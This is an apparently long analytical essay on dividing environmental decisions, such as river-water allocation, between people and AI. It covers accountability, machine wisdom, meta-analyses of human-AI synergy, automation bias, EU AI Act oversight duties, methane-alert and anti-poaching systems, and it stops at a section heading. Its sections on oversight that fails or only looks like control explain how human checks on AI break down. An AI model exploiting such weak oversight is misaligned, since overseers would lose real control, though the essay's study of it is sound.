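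The bridge comparison does not fit the division of the water, because everyone agrees that a collapsed bridge has failed, but people may disagree about whether a water plan has. If the machine's plan restores the reeds and empties the farm villages, the ecologists may call it a success and the farmers a disaster. No single tolerance level for failure can cover both judgements. The authority can still pay compensation and explain why it bought the system. But if it is asked why the reeds came before the villages, it can only report that the machine ranked them that way or adopt the machine's reasons as its own. If it adopts them, and could have rejected them, people have taken back authority over the choice.

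*AI on the path to good decisions* recommends holding people and AI systems to one standard of accountability. It argues that their contributions are now so closely intertwined that rules based on a clear boundary between them are obsolete. The contributions are indeed intertwined, but public accountability, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci define it following Bovens, involves explaining one's conduct to a forum that can question and judge it, and possibly facing consequences. An AI system might answer the forum's questions better than most directors would, but it is much harder to say what consequence it could face that would mean anything to a farmer who has lost the land.

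Some of the gap should close as AI becomes more predictable and better at explaining itself. The gap that remains is a reason for people to make the decision themselves rather than just sign it. If an official signs a plan without being able to defend it, the farmers have someone to blame, but that person can't give them reasons for the plan.

### Can a machine be wise?

The third objection is that people must make decisions about wicked problems because those decisions require wisdom, which nobody can build into a machine. The premise about machines draws on Ackoff's claim that people will never be able to assign the generation of wisdom to automata. His claim comes from a tradition that ranks wisdom above data, information and knowledge because wisdom determines what to use the other three for.

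Wisdom might be hard to program because people acquire it through practice. According to Xiang, they develop ecophronesis by improvising when a moral problem has no precedent, reflecting on what happened, imitating people who are good at it and keeping journals. Lekka-Kowalik (2021), in *Morality in the AI World*, likewise argues that no one can deduce a decision from a general principle. For example, we should feed the hungry, but perhaps not a hungry patient who has just had a stomach operation.

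These descriptions capture human wisdom well, but they are rather weak evidence that machines can't have any. A system trained on medical records could well detect the operation. Machines also learn from practice and by imitation, and AlphaZero shows that a machine can acquire a skill in a way no person has.

Lekka-Kowalik also reports a more ambitious view, that AI would be "morally better" than people. On this view, a machine would be free of the emotion, partiality and personal vices that distort human moral judgement. It would also collect more data and find more alternatives. It might even meet dilemmas that people have never faced because of their limited capacities, and people could then learn from studying its decisions, much as Xiang's practitioners do.

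Freedom from personal bias does not make a machine neutral, though. Lekka-Kowalik imagines an AI system that distributes respirators in a hospital. Two patients need the last respirator, and each will die without it. The system needs some basis for deciding whether it matters that one is a child or a famous writer, and philosophers disagree about which philosophy should supply that basis. Lekka-Kowalik concludes that autonomous AI needs an artificial conscience that can judge actions and then judge whether its own judgement was right, but takes no position on whether anyone can build one.

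Comparisons of this kind often make human decision-making look better than it is. Przegalinska makes this point in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, against Dariusz Jemielniak's argument that AI makes organisations less rational. Real organisations often correct their errors without questioning their aims, and they learn to treat warning signs as normal, as happened before the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Przegalinska asks whether officials with AI question their assumptions more or less than officials without it, and finds the evidence mixed.

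Przegalinska also objects to drawing general conclusions from particular failures. One health-care algorithm used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how much care they needed. This was misleading because use of health care differed by race for reasons other than need. The equivalent mistake in the valley would be to estimate a farm's water needs from how much water its owner could afford. Przegalinska sees such failures as a reason to choose better measures and check for bias, which people and machines can both do.

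Some researchers who agree with Ackoff about today's systems do not accept the word "never". Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom* describes a study with the psychologist Sam Johnson as co-lead author. He thinks that AI lacks wisdom and that wisdom matters more as AI's other abilities grow. The researchers still treat wise reasoning as something developers could build in. They describe it as considering several perspectives, recognising uncertainty and adapting to context, which all sound like skills a machine could get better at.

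The wisdom argument is the weakest of the four as a lasting reason for human involvement, because it rests on Ackoff's prediction about technology, which may turn out to be wrong.

Even if a machine became wise, its wisdom would not entitle it to decide. The philosopher David Estlund reached the same conclusion about people, and Danaher modelled the argument about algocracy on his. Estlund argues that giving all the power to the citizens who know best which outcomes are good would not make government more legitimate, because a government must be able to justify its procedures to the people it rules, for reasons that they can understand and accept. The valley would be foolish to ignore its wisest resident or a wise machine, but their wisdom would not oblige anyone to obey them.

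### What people lose when they stop deciding

For Lekka-Kowalik, a decision joins two judgements, "this should be done" and "I will do this". The second judgement makes the person the source of the action and also changes that person. Someone who decides to commit a murder, for example, has started to become a murderer. Communities may change in a similar way. If the residents of a valley argue their way to a plan for sharing water in a dry year, they have made a decision together, which they would not have done if a machine had given them the same plan.

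Levine (2026) approaches the same idea in *Will AI Solve Our Wicked Problems?* by considering three views of how people answer questions about values.

On the first view, people simply want some things and dislike others, and it is better for them to get what they want. An AI system feels nothing, so it has no wants that should count. Since people want different things, they must decide together rather than leave the decision to a computer. Levine sees two weaknesses in this view. Some people want terrible things, and if the aim is to satisfy as many wants as possible, a computer might do this best.

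The second view holds that value questions have right answers. If the right choice is whatever produces the most total welfare, a machine could calculate it with less bias than a person. But philosophers have not agreed on a formula, and Levine doubts that good moral reasoning follows one. People seem to judge a school or a market as a whole, without adding up separate variables. Many residents probably judge the wetland that way too, which would help explain why none of the 570 measures of biodiversity seems to capture what they care about.

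The third view is that all moral opinions are subjective, including the opinion that we should satisfy everyone's preferences. It would then make no difference whether we used a computer or rolled a die. Levine replies that it certainly does matter what we do, but gives no further argument.

None of the three gives a secure reason to keep people in charge. The first two leave room for a sufficiently good machine, and the third has no objection to any machine. Levine's worry about losing "the intrinsic value of being decision-makers" has to stand by itself:

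1. Taking part in decisions about a shared life is valuable apart from the results.
2. Full outsourcing would put an end to it.
3. Full outsourcing therefore costs people something valuable, even when it produces better decisions.

Levine asserts the first premise without defending it, so readers who don't already accept it may not be persuaded. The conclusion is also limited, because a drawback can be worth accepting, and the people of a valley about to lose its river might reasonably accept this one.

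The best reply comes from Levine's own comparison of AI with a social institution. Researchers have spent half a century building integrated assessment models, which estimate the global effects of carbon emissions and the costs and benefits of proposed remedies. The models combine thousands of findings, on subjects from deforestation in Brazil to tax credits in Germany, and no one can understand more than a tiny part of what goes into them. The models are still a human product, as is a large language model. Labour markets set wages that nobody in particular chose, and people who live with those wages still think of themselves as self-governing. Letting an AI system allocate water might involve giving up no more self-government than letting markets set wages.

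The comparison with law, democracy and science works better for where AI comes from than for who can change it. Levine notes that AI works by different rules, and admits to a bias towards thinking those rules worse. Citizens can campaign against a law, and scientists can publish evidence against a finding, but the developers of an AI system can change its instructions, and with them how the valley shares its water, without asking anyone who lives there. Giving the system power over the water would therefore give some of that power to the company that develops it.

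A more practical reply is that deciding takes time, and many people would rather do something else. Most residents of the valley have never sat on a water committee, and a farmer might happily give up the chance in return for a reliable allocation. People who make such decisions for a living have the most to lose. Levine points out that employers pay for decisions because they assume the decision-maker knows things, and that nobody pays for preferences. If machines come to know more, these experts may be the first to be replaced.

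The experts' jobs and the residents' self-government are separate matters. A valley could replace most of its water experts with an AI system and then let all its residents argue about what the river is for, so that more people take part in the decision than before. The value of taking part in decisions is a much stronger reason to involve the public in setting goals than to keep a professional planner in control.

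Residents could also vote in a referendum to hand all decisions about the river to an AI system. Under one of the Asilomar Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. The referendum would seem to satisfy this principle on the day of the vote. Thirty years later, many residents would have had no vote on the arrangement, and the choice would be theirs only if they could still reverse it.

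## Whether human involvement improves the decision

Many people defend partnership on the more practical ground that people and AI make better decisions together than either would alone. Experiments so far support only part of this claim.

The evidence supports augmentation, which means that a person working with AI does better than the person alone. It mostly does not support synergy, which means that the two together do better than either alone. Augmentation is a good reason for a water authority to give its hydrologists an AI forecasting tool. But if the tool forecasts better than they do, only synergy would justify letting them adjust its forecasts for the sake of accuracy.

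### Better than people alone, worse than the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Every experiment compared people using AI to people working without it. Only 54 experiments, which supplied 171 of the results, also tested the AI by itself.

They used Hedges' g to put different tests on one scale. It is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Suppose people working alone score 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If g is 0.53, people using AI score 65.3 on average, which is higher than about 70% of people working alone if the scores follow a bell curve. A negative g means the combination of people and AI did worse than whatever it was compared with.

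| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2024 figures come from an earlier analysis of 370 results by the same three researchers. The two analyses agree even though they share almost no studies. The 2026 estimate in the second row could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.52 and −0.18, so that row doesn't show that teams are getting worse.

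The comparison with the better partner is demanding because researchers identify that partner after seeing the scores, and in a small experiment the higher score may be partly due to luck. A water authority has to choose before it knows the results, but one that has tested its forecasting tool for several years should have a good idea of whether the tool or its staff forecast better.

Results also varied widely between experiments. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers in English, and they warn that the few experiments that tested AI alone may not be typical. Their averages combine gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, and do not cover long-term effects such as loss of skill.

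AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A model from a different company rechecked samples of 30 and agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. The model found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues want larger independent checks because models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

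The most useful finding for designing a partnership is that teams did better, relative to both people alone and the better partner alone, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. If dividing the work made no real difference, a gap in synergy this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. This evidence is modest because the researchers examined many features without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

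The result also depends on which partner is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, teams beat the better partner by 0.46 when the person was stronger and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. In 2026, people gained more from working with AI when the AI was stronger. Both findings can be true because a strong AI can teach a person a lot and still be hard to improve on.

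### When a weaker partner can help

Suppose the valley's hydrologist and an AI system each forecast whether the river will fall below a safe level in 100 different weeks. The hydrologist is right 70 times and the AI 80 times, and their mistakes are independent. On average, their answers divide like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Hydrologist right** | 56 | 14 |
| **Hydrologist wrong** | 24 | 6 |

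The hydrologist and the AI disagree in 38 weeks. If the pair settle those weeks by tossing a coin, they get half of them right, for a total of 56 + 19 = 75 correct forecasts. This is better than the hydrologist alone but worse than the AI alone, as the meta-analyses found. To beat the AI, the pair must choose the correct forecast in more than 24 of the 38 weeks, or about 63% of them. If they always chose correctly, they would get 94 forecasts right.

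The hydrologist therefore needs to know when to overrule the AI, but doesn't need to be more accurate than it. If the hydrologist overrules it in ten weeks and is right in six of them, the team is right in 80 + 6 − 4 = 82 weeks. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves this more generally. If the AI is the more accurate partner and the team always keeps an answer on which both agree, the team achieves synergy if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong.

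They compared this theory with seven medical studies, in which doctors gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Heart tracings | 59 | 70 | 66 |
| Bleeding risk in endoscopy | 73 | 83 | 78 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78 | 81 | 80 |
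| Ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 |

Doctors and AI together outperformed either alone only in the last three studies, where the doctors, working alone, were more accurate than the AI. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI advice, and none was designed to test the theory, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

In the four failures, doctors went wrong mainly by ignoring good advice from the AI, perhaps because they had already committed themselves to an answer. By Campagner and colleagues' own counts, doctors kept their first answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements with the AI, and they were wrong more often than right when they did. With the knee scans, they kept their answer 440 times and were right 202 times. Campagner and colleagues instead describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages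 people from correcting it.

Even a hydrologist with excellent judgement can't help much if she and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose the AI's 20 wrong forecasts all fall among the hydrologist's 30. The two then disagree in only ten weeks, and the AI is right in all of them, so choosing between their forecasts can't produce more than 80 correct ones. Their mistakes could easily overlap like this if both learned from the same records, which contain no drought as long as the next one.

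In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) study rules that combine two partners' answers using each partner's confidence. In their model, some such rule can beat the better partner if and only if the correlation between the partners' errors is below a threshold. Confidence helps only when it tracks accuracy, so a partner who is equally sure of every answer gives the team little help in choosing between answers. The model's predictions closely matched the accuracy of 4,000 human-AI pairings that classified images.

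The simple formula for the threshold applies only when both partners are barely better than a coin toss, so it cannot give a threshold for the river forecasts. It also fits poorly with Guo and colleagues' explanation, because it allows a higher correlation as accuracy rises, while they write that nearly perfect partners need almost none. The general lesson about shared mistakes is more reliable than any specific number.

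### How chess teams fell behind

The hydrologist's task gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the hydrologist is still right 70% of the time, they disagree in 320 of every 1,000 weeks, and the AI is right in 285 of those. The team must now pick the correct forecast in more than 89% of disagreements to beat the AI, up from 63%. Even if the team always picked correctly, it would add only 35 correct forecasts per 1,000 weeks, compared with 140 before.

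Chess inspired much of the early enthusiasm for human-machine partnership. In 1998, the world champion Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 without computers. In 2005, two American amateurs running three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with machines could matter more than a strong player or a strong machine.

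The conclusion was reasonable for the computers of 2005. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions to examine and which program's advice to follow, and the programs still had weaknesses that a person could spot. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human player, and a grandmaster who overrules one at normal playing speed is much more likely to choose a worse move than a better one.

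Human-computer teams still compete in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider a move and many events allow computers. Nearly all top-level games now end in draws, which makes it hard to tell how much the people contribute. They still use the machines well, but partnership no longer offers the clear advantage that made the 2005 tournament famous.

The reason chess seemed to give for human involvement therefore weakens as AI improves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found signs of the same thing in *Confirmation bias*, which re-examined an earlier experiment where people with a language model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the human-model teams' success may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's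 answers to the rest, which works only while people know things the model doesn't.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were misled less, but they still did much worse than usual.

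The study of colorectal lesions found milder automation bias and a better outcome. In 1,494 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI directly contradicted it with a wrong one. Doctors switched to the AI's answer in 540 of these cases (36%). In the 1,078 cases where the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, doctors accepted the correction 827 times. The gains outweighed the losses, so a team can show considerable automation bias and still outperform either partner alone.

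Better AI may make people less careful. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI assistant examined job applications less closely, and made worse choices, than recruiters whose assistant was deliberately imperfect. An engineer who has seen three years of correct sluice-gate settings has little reason to study tomorrow's closely, and is likely to miss a rare error.

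Telling people to check an answer does not always help. In one of the studies by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from GPT-4, an old model, and became more confident in them after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, showing people arguments for both possible answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

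Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers, but Campagner and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation can make people accept a wrong answer. Campagner's group suggests that the system show where it is uncertain or present alternative answers. For the river, that might mean a warning that the tool has no data from a spring this dry, so the hydrologist would know where to look.

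### Europe's duty of human oversight

Lawmakers have often responded to the risks of AI by requiring a person to supervise it. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

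- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Either a human in the loop or a human on the loop could meet these requirements.

The duty applies to few of the decisions that make environmental problems wicked. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas in which stand-alone systems can count as high-risk, which include education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure but not land use, fisheries, forestry or conservation. Environmental systems count as high-risk mainly when they are safety components of critical infrastructure.

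The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples of high-risk systems. They include systems that monitor pressure in drinking-water pipes, predict sewage overflows that affect drinking water, or link water levels to the management of locks for road traffic. They exclude systems that forecast energy demand or predict when a gas pipeline will need maintenance.

A 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems that only optimise performance or make a service more efficient do not qualify. Under this approach, Article 14 would probably cover a pressure sensor in the city's water pipes but not an AI planner that decides how much water the farms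 receive, even if the plan puts half of them out of business.

The same amendment postponed the duty. For stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that would check compliance.

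According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt from the oversight duty unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030, so a public water company could run an existing system for several years before anyone had to show that people could oversee it.

### Oversight that only looks like control

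Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 government policies in a 2022 paper. As Margondai and colleagues summarise it, he concluded that people largely cannot do the oversight that such policies ask of them. The policies can then do harm by creating a false sense of security and making a flawed system look legitimate. For example, a council might reject a faulty water planner if it ran by itself, but accept it because an engineer signs every release.

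The evidence on automation bias gives this criticism considerable support, but it doesn't show that all oversight fails. In three of the seven medical studies, people corrected the AI well enough to outperform it. An authority could test whether its own staff do so by planting known errors and counting how many the overseer catches, as Margondai and colleagues suggest. They also suggest regular practice to maintain overseers' skills, as pilots have. If the authority slipped 20 false forecasts into a year's work and the engineer caught three, it would know that the engineer's signature was little protection against errors.

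Regulators would need tests like this to enforce Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether overseers understand a system or remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much. Overseers who are aware of this tendency may still trust the system too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. An engineer who has 300 approvals to review in a morning will probably accept most of them, however well the provider has explained this danger.

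Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. This is more demanding than naming a supervisor, but it suits a decision that will affect a valley for decades, and it recognizes that the best decision may be not to buy the system.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that a person supervising an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the system fails despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 2009 Air France crash, in which the autopilot switched off over the Atlantic and the crew had to fly by hand. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had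 left them with little practice for that situation.

This is the reverse of Matthias's responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly take the blame, but the same arrangement can produce both. If the gates flood a village at night, the engineer on duty will look responsible because they had a stop button, even if the warning left 40 seconds to understand what was happening. The blame would be unfair and would distract from the officials who chose the system and decided how many people should watch it.

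Removing the engineer would end the unfairness to them but would not protect the village. It would be better to match responsibility to control. The authority could accept liability for the system and hold the engineer to account only for what someone with the same time, training and information could have done. It could also set the gates to stop safely by default when a forecast is doubtful, so nobody has to act within 40 seconds.

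### Decisions that nobody can mark

These experiments score answers as right or wrong, or on another scale the researchers have chosen, and wicked problems can't be scored this way. Researchers can check whether a scan shows a lesion or whether the river fell below the safe level, but there is no correct answer to how much water the wetland should have. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, explain that researchers can measure synergy only afterwards, once they know the true answers. The division of the river has no true answer, so researchers could never measure synergy for that decision.

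If the valley's council overrules an AI planner to save two farm villages, and the reeds suffer as a result, whether the council improved the decision depends on how one weighs the villages against the reeds.

These experiments are therefore relevant to only some parts of the decision. An authority should take the shortfall of −0.35 seriously when it decides whether staff may adjust a good flow forecast, because next week's gauge reading will show whether the adjustment improved it. The same figure is not a reason to let the machine choose between the reeds and the villages, and the gain of 0.53 does not prove that a council with an AI adviser will choose better.

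Even where answers can be scored as right or wrong, accuracy is not the only thing that matters. Ferrario and colleagues note that a team can beat both partners and still perform badly if both were poor. A team can also improve on average while making more mistakes for a particular group. If joint forecasts became better for the large farms near the gauges and worse for the smallholders upstream, a single score for the whole valley could hide the change. The improvement may also take more staff time than it is worth.

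The experiments are also a poor model of how people in a valley make decisions together. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that existing formal work mostly covers one person and one AI system, while many real settings involve more. Guo and colleagues exclude discussions in which people come up with new answers, so the limits they describe don't apply to a meeting where a farmer and an ecologist agree to flood the rice fields in winter, when the birds need the fields and they aren't being used for rice.

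## How environmental work is divided between people and AI

Teams tend to do better when people and AI handle different parts of a task, but that finding does not show who should do which part. Designers of cockpits and control rooms have worked on this problem for decades, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave them a scheme that also suits environmental work. It divides the work a machine can take over into four kinds: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers then set a level of automation for each, from fully manual to fully automatic.

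| Kind of work | With little automation | With a lot of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | An engineer reads the river gauges | Sensors and satellites report every hour |
| Analysing it | A hydrologist estimates next week's flow | AI forecasts the flow and flags odd readings |
| Choosing | The council compares plans and votes | AI picks an allocation |
| Acting | Staff open the gates by hand | The gates move by themselves |

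A river authority could automate everything here except the choice and still have a partnership.

People can delegate a choice to an AI system to different degrees. The system can list the options, recommend one, act once a person approves, act unless a person objects within ten minutes, or act first and report afterwards. An authority might let the system change tomorrow's gate settings and report afterwards, but allow it only to list the options for a new dam.

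Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An engineer who no longer reads the gauges has to notice when a sensor has failed, which is a different skill. The researchers therefore judge a level of automation first by its effect on people, including their workload, their awareness of the situation and the skills they lose. They then consider how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes are. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) adds that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a bad design choice, especially when society still holds them responsible for the result.

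### The steps of a structured decision

The scheme suits a control room better than a council meeting because it treats choosing as a single kind of work. In conservation, choosing includes everything from defining the problem to the final vote. Structured decision-making, a method that US wildlife agencies teach their staff, breaks choosing into steps. The division of labour below is one reasonable way to apply that method to the river valley.

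| Step | In the river valley | What AI can do | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | What the decision covers, and by when | Summarise the laws and past disputes | The bodies with authority over the river |
| Objectives | Reeds, harvests and city supply, with a measure for each | Suggest measures and point out overlaps | The people the decision affects |
| Alternatives | Lower quotas, canal repairs, winter flooding of fields | Search thousands of combinations | Anyone can add one |
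| Consequences | What each option does to each objective | Make most of the forecasts | Scientists, who check them |
| Trade-offs | How much harvest to give up for more reeds | Show what each option gains and loses | The people the decision affects |
| Choice | A plan, and a date for reviewing it | Draft the order | The body that answers for it |

AI can help most with the steps on alternatives and consequences, where a planner like CAPTAIN is used. It can also shorten the list of alternatives without making a value judgement. If plan A leaves 60 hectares of reeds and a harvest of 900 tonnes, and plan B leaves 50 hectares and 850 tonnes at the same cost, nobody who cares only about reeds, harvest and cost would pick B, so the AI can delete it before the council meets. As with an objective function, this is safe only if the table lists everything that matters, including whether plan A requires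 a family to sell its farm.

The steps don't run strictly in order. If a forecast shows that every plan dries out the wetland by 2050, people may go back and redefine the problem, which they can do only if they still control its definition.

### The UN's methane alerts

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs one of the best-documented partnerships between people and AI in environmental work. Its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) finds large methane leaks from space and notifies governments and companies, which can then fix them. Methane traps about 80 times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide over 20 years but stays in the air for only about a decade, so stopping a leak slows warming quickly.

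Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025), in *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources*, describe the part of the system that they built, which uses three imaging instruments in orbit:

1. An instrument records sunlight reflected from the ground in many narrow bands of colour.
2. A standard filter looks for methane's signature in each pixel. Roads, solar panels and sand dunes can produce a similar signal.
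3. Five neural networks, trained separately, examine the filtered image and an ordinary colour image. The system averages their outputs and outlines possible plumes.
4. At least two analysts check each plume independently. They can see maps of wells and pipelines, the wind, and images of the same place on other days. A third analyst must confirm a plume before UNEP notifies anyone.
5. A contact in the government or company investigates and reports back. Later images can show whether the leak has stopped.

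The networks don't receive the image's location, although including it slightly reduced false alarms in tests. Růžička and colleagues feared that the networks would memorise the sites of earlier leaks and do worse in new places. The analysts do see the location, so they and the networks are less likely to make the same mistakes when checking an image.

The team tested the method on 200 full satellite scenes containing 311 known plumes.

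| Method | Plumes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with a simple threshold | 225 | 79,273 |
| One network (average of five) | 213 | 3,565 |
| Five networks combined | 207 | 1,501 |

The simple filter raised 79,000 false alarms for 200 scenes, too many for any team of analysts to check. The networks removed about 98% of them, though they found slightly fewer plumes than the filter.

In its first eleven months of real use, the system processed 25,024 scenes. Analysts confirmed 2,851 of the AI's detections as real plumes and rejected 28,738, about ten for every one they confirmed. They also found 1,076 plumes that the AI had missed, so it caught 73% of all the plumes they identified. UNEP sent 834 notifications as a result.

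According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), UNEP's own 2026 report, *Spotlighting Opportunity*, found that AI had identified a higher share, 80–85%, of confirmed detections before experts reviewed them, and that it let analysts process 12 to 15 times more data. The system has analysed over 1.3 million satellite observations since 2023. Coal may explain part of the gap between 73% and UNEP's figure. Růžička and colleagues' networks found 79% of confirmed oil and gas plumes but only 63% of those from coal mines, which are often in mountains where plumes have different shapes. Coal plumes also made up little of the training data.

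Both percentages leave out plumes that the AI and the analysts both missed. The AI's 1,076 misses were found only because analysts searched the scenes themselves as well as checking alerts. If they had only approved or rejected the alerts, the system would have appeared to miss nothing. According to UNEP's report, quoted in Jamaica Gleaner's *Earth Today* (2026), such finds "feed directly into ongoing model refinement", so the analysts' own searches also produce the training examples the AI most needs.

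*Explainable Comparison of Feature-Based and Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes a methane pipeline that, like UNEP's, checks detections twice. One model finds possible plumes, a second model screens out false ones, and two independent experts check what remains before publication.

People may not stay better than AI at finding plumes for long. Batchu (2026), in *A new deep learning model maps global methane emissions from space*, reports that a model from Google and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, trained on 3.6 million simulated plumes, detects 50% more plumes than human experts. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026), which describes the same model, also reports substantially more false positives than in catalogues vetted by experts. The false positives are a good reason to keep analysts as checkers for now, but a weaker reason to rely on them to find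 plumes. Both reasons are temporary. The reason for having someone at UNEP take responsibility for a notification should last longer, because the notification tells a government that a particular site on its territory is leaking.

#### What happens after an alert

Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) reports that operators had dealt with 46 major sources in 13 countries by November 2026, following MARS's work. UNEP compares the effect to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. The comparison needs some care. Baker explains in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* that the 1.2 million tonnes often quoted for the first 41 sources is what they had released since early 2023. That figure therefore doesn't measure how much methane was kept out of the air.

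AI did not find all of the leaks either. Růžička and colleagues credit machine learning with making at least one repair possible during their study period. The wind had blown out a flare at an oil field in Libya, so gas that should have burned was escaping. The AI detected the leak, UNEP sent a notification, and the operator relit the flare.

The weakest part of the system is the human response. In a June 2026 press release, UNEP (2026) counted more than 5,000 alerts and said that only 13% receive a response, meaning that somebody investigates and reports back. The response rate rose from 1% in 2024 to more than 12% by the time of UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025), partly because UNEP worked more closely with governments. UNEP also began grouping plumes by source, so that a contact receives one alert about a leaking site rather than a new one for every satellite image.

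Better detection can do little about the other 87%. The satellites also detect only leaks above roughly 100 kilograms an hour, so even a perfect AI would miss smaller ones.

### Sending rangers to look for snares

Methane alerts leave others to decide what to do, but in patrol planning the AI also recommends where people should go. Xu and colleagues list patrol planning among the ways AI could help managers act as well as monitor, and they note that most conservation areas lack money, staff and equipment. A park with 30 rangers, for example, cannot search all of its 5,000 square kilometres of forest.

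The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, or PAWS, comes from a research group led by the computer scientist Milind Tambe. Lily Xu, the first author of the workshop paper, also worked on it. The system uses records of rangers' past patrol routes and the snares and camps they found, along with maps of terrain, roads and rivers. It divides the park into cells, estimates the chance that a patrol would find signs of poaching in each, and proposes routes. Managers decide whether to use the routes, and rangers can turn back if a river is in flood or armed men are camped ahead.

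The records are difficult to learn from. In one Cambodian sanctuary, about one record showed poaching for every 200 that didn't. Rangers may also have missed a well-hidden snare in a cell with none recorded, or never gone there. PAWS therefore estimates the uncertainty of its prediction for each cell. In calculations on past data, accounting for that uncertainty when planning routes increased the snares detected by an average of 30%.

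The group also ran field tests in Uganda and Cambodia. It sent rangers to areas the model had rated as high, medium or low risk, but didn't tell them the ratings, so they had no reason to search the high-risk areas harder. For the same effort, the rangers found more signs of poaching in the areas with higher predicted risk. This is stronger evidence than most environmental AI has, because the model made its predictions before the rangers searched.

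Finding more snares is evidence that the system predicts well, but it doesn't show that fewer animals die, because poachers can set new snares or move to places where patrols have become rare. The system also learns from patrols that it helped to plan. If it sends rangers to the eastern valleys every month, its records of the western ones become outdated, and it may keep rating them as safe. Sending some patrols to randomly chosen cells would mean finding a few fewer snares now, but it would show whether the map was still accurate. Those patrols would serve the same purpose as the methane analysts' unaided search.

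Decisions about where to patrol are fairly easy to reverse, since rangers sent to the wrong valley can be sent elsewhere the next week. Decisions about what to do with the people they meet there are much harder to undo. A map cell's risk score doesn't show whether a particular villager collecting firewood is a poacher, and a manager who lets it influence a search or an arrest has gone beyond automating detection and begun to automate suspicion of individuals.

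### Releasing water before a storm

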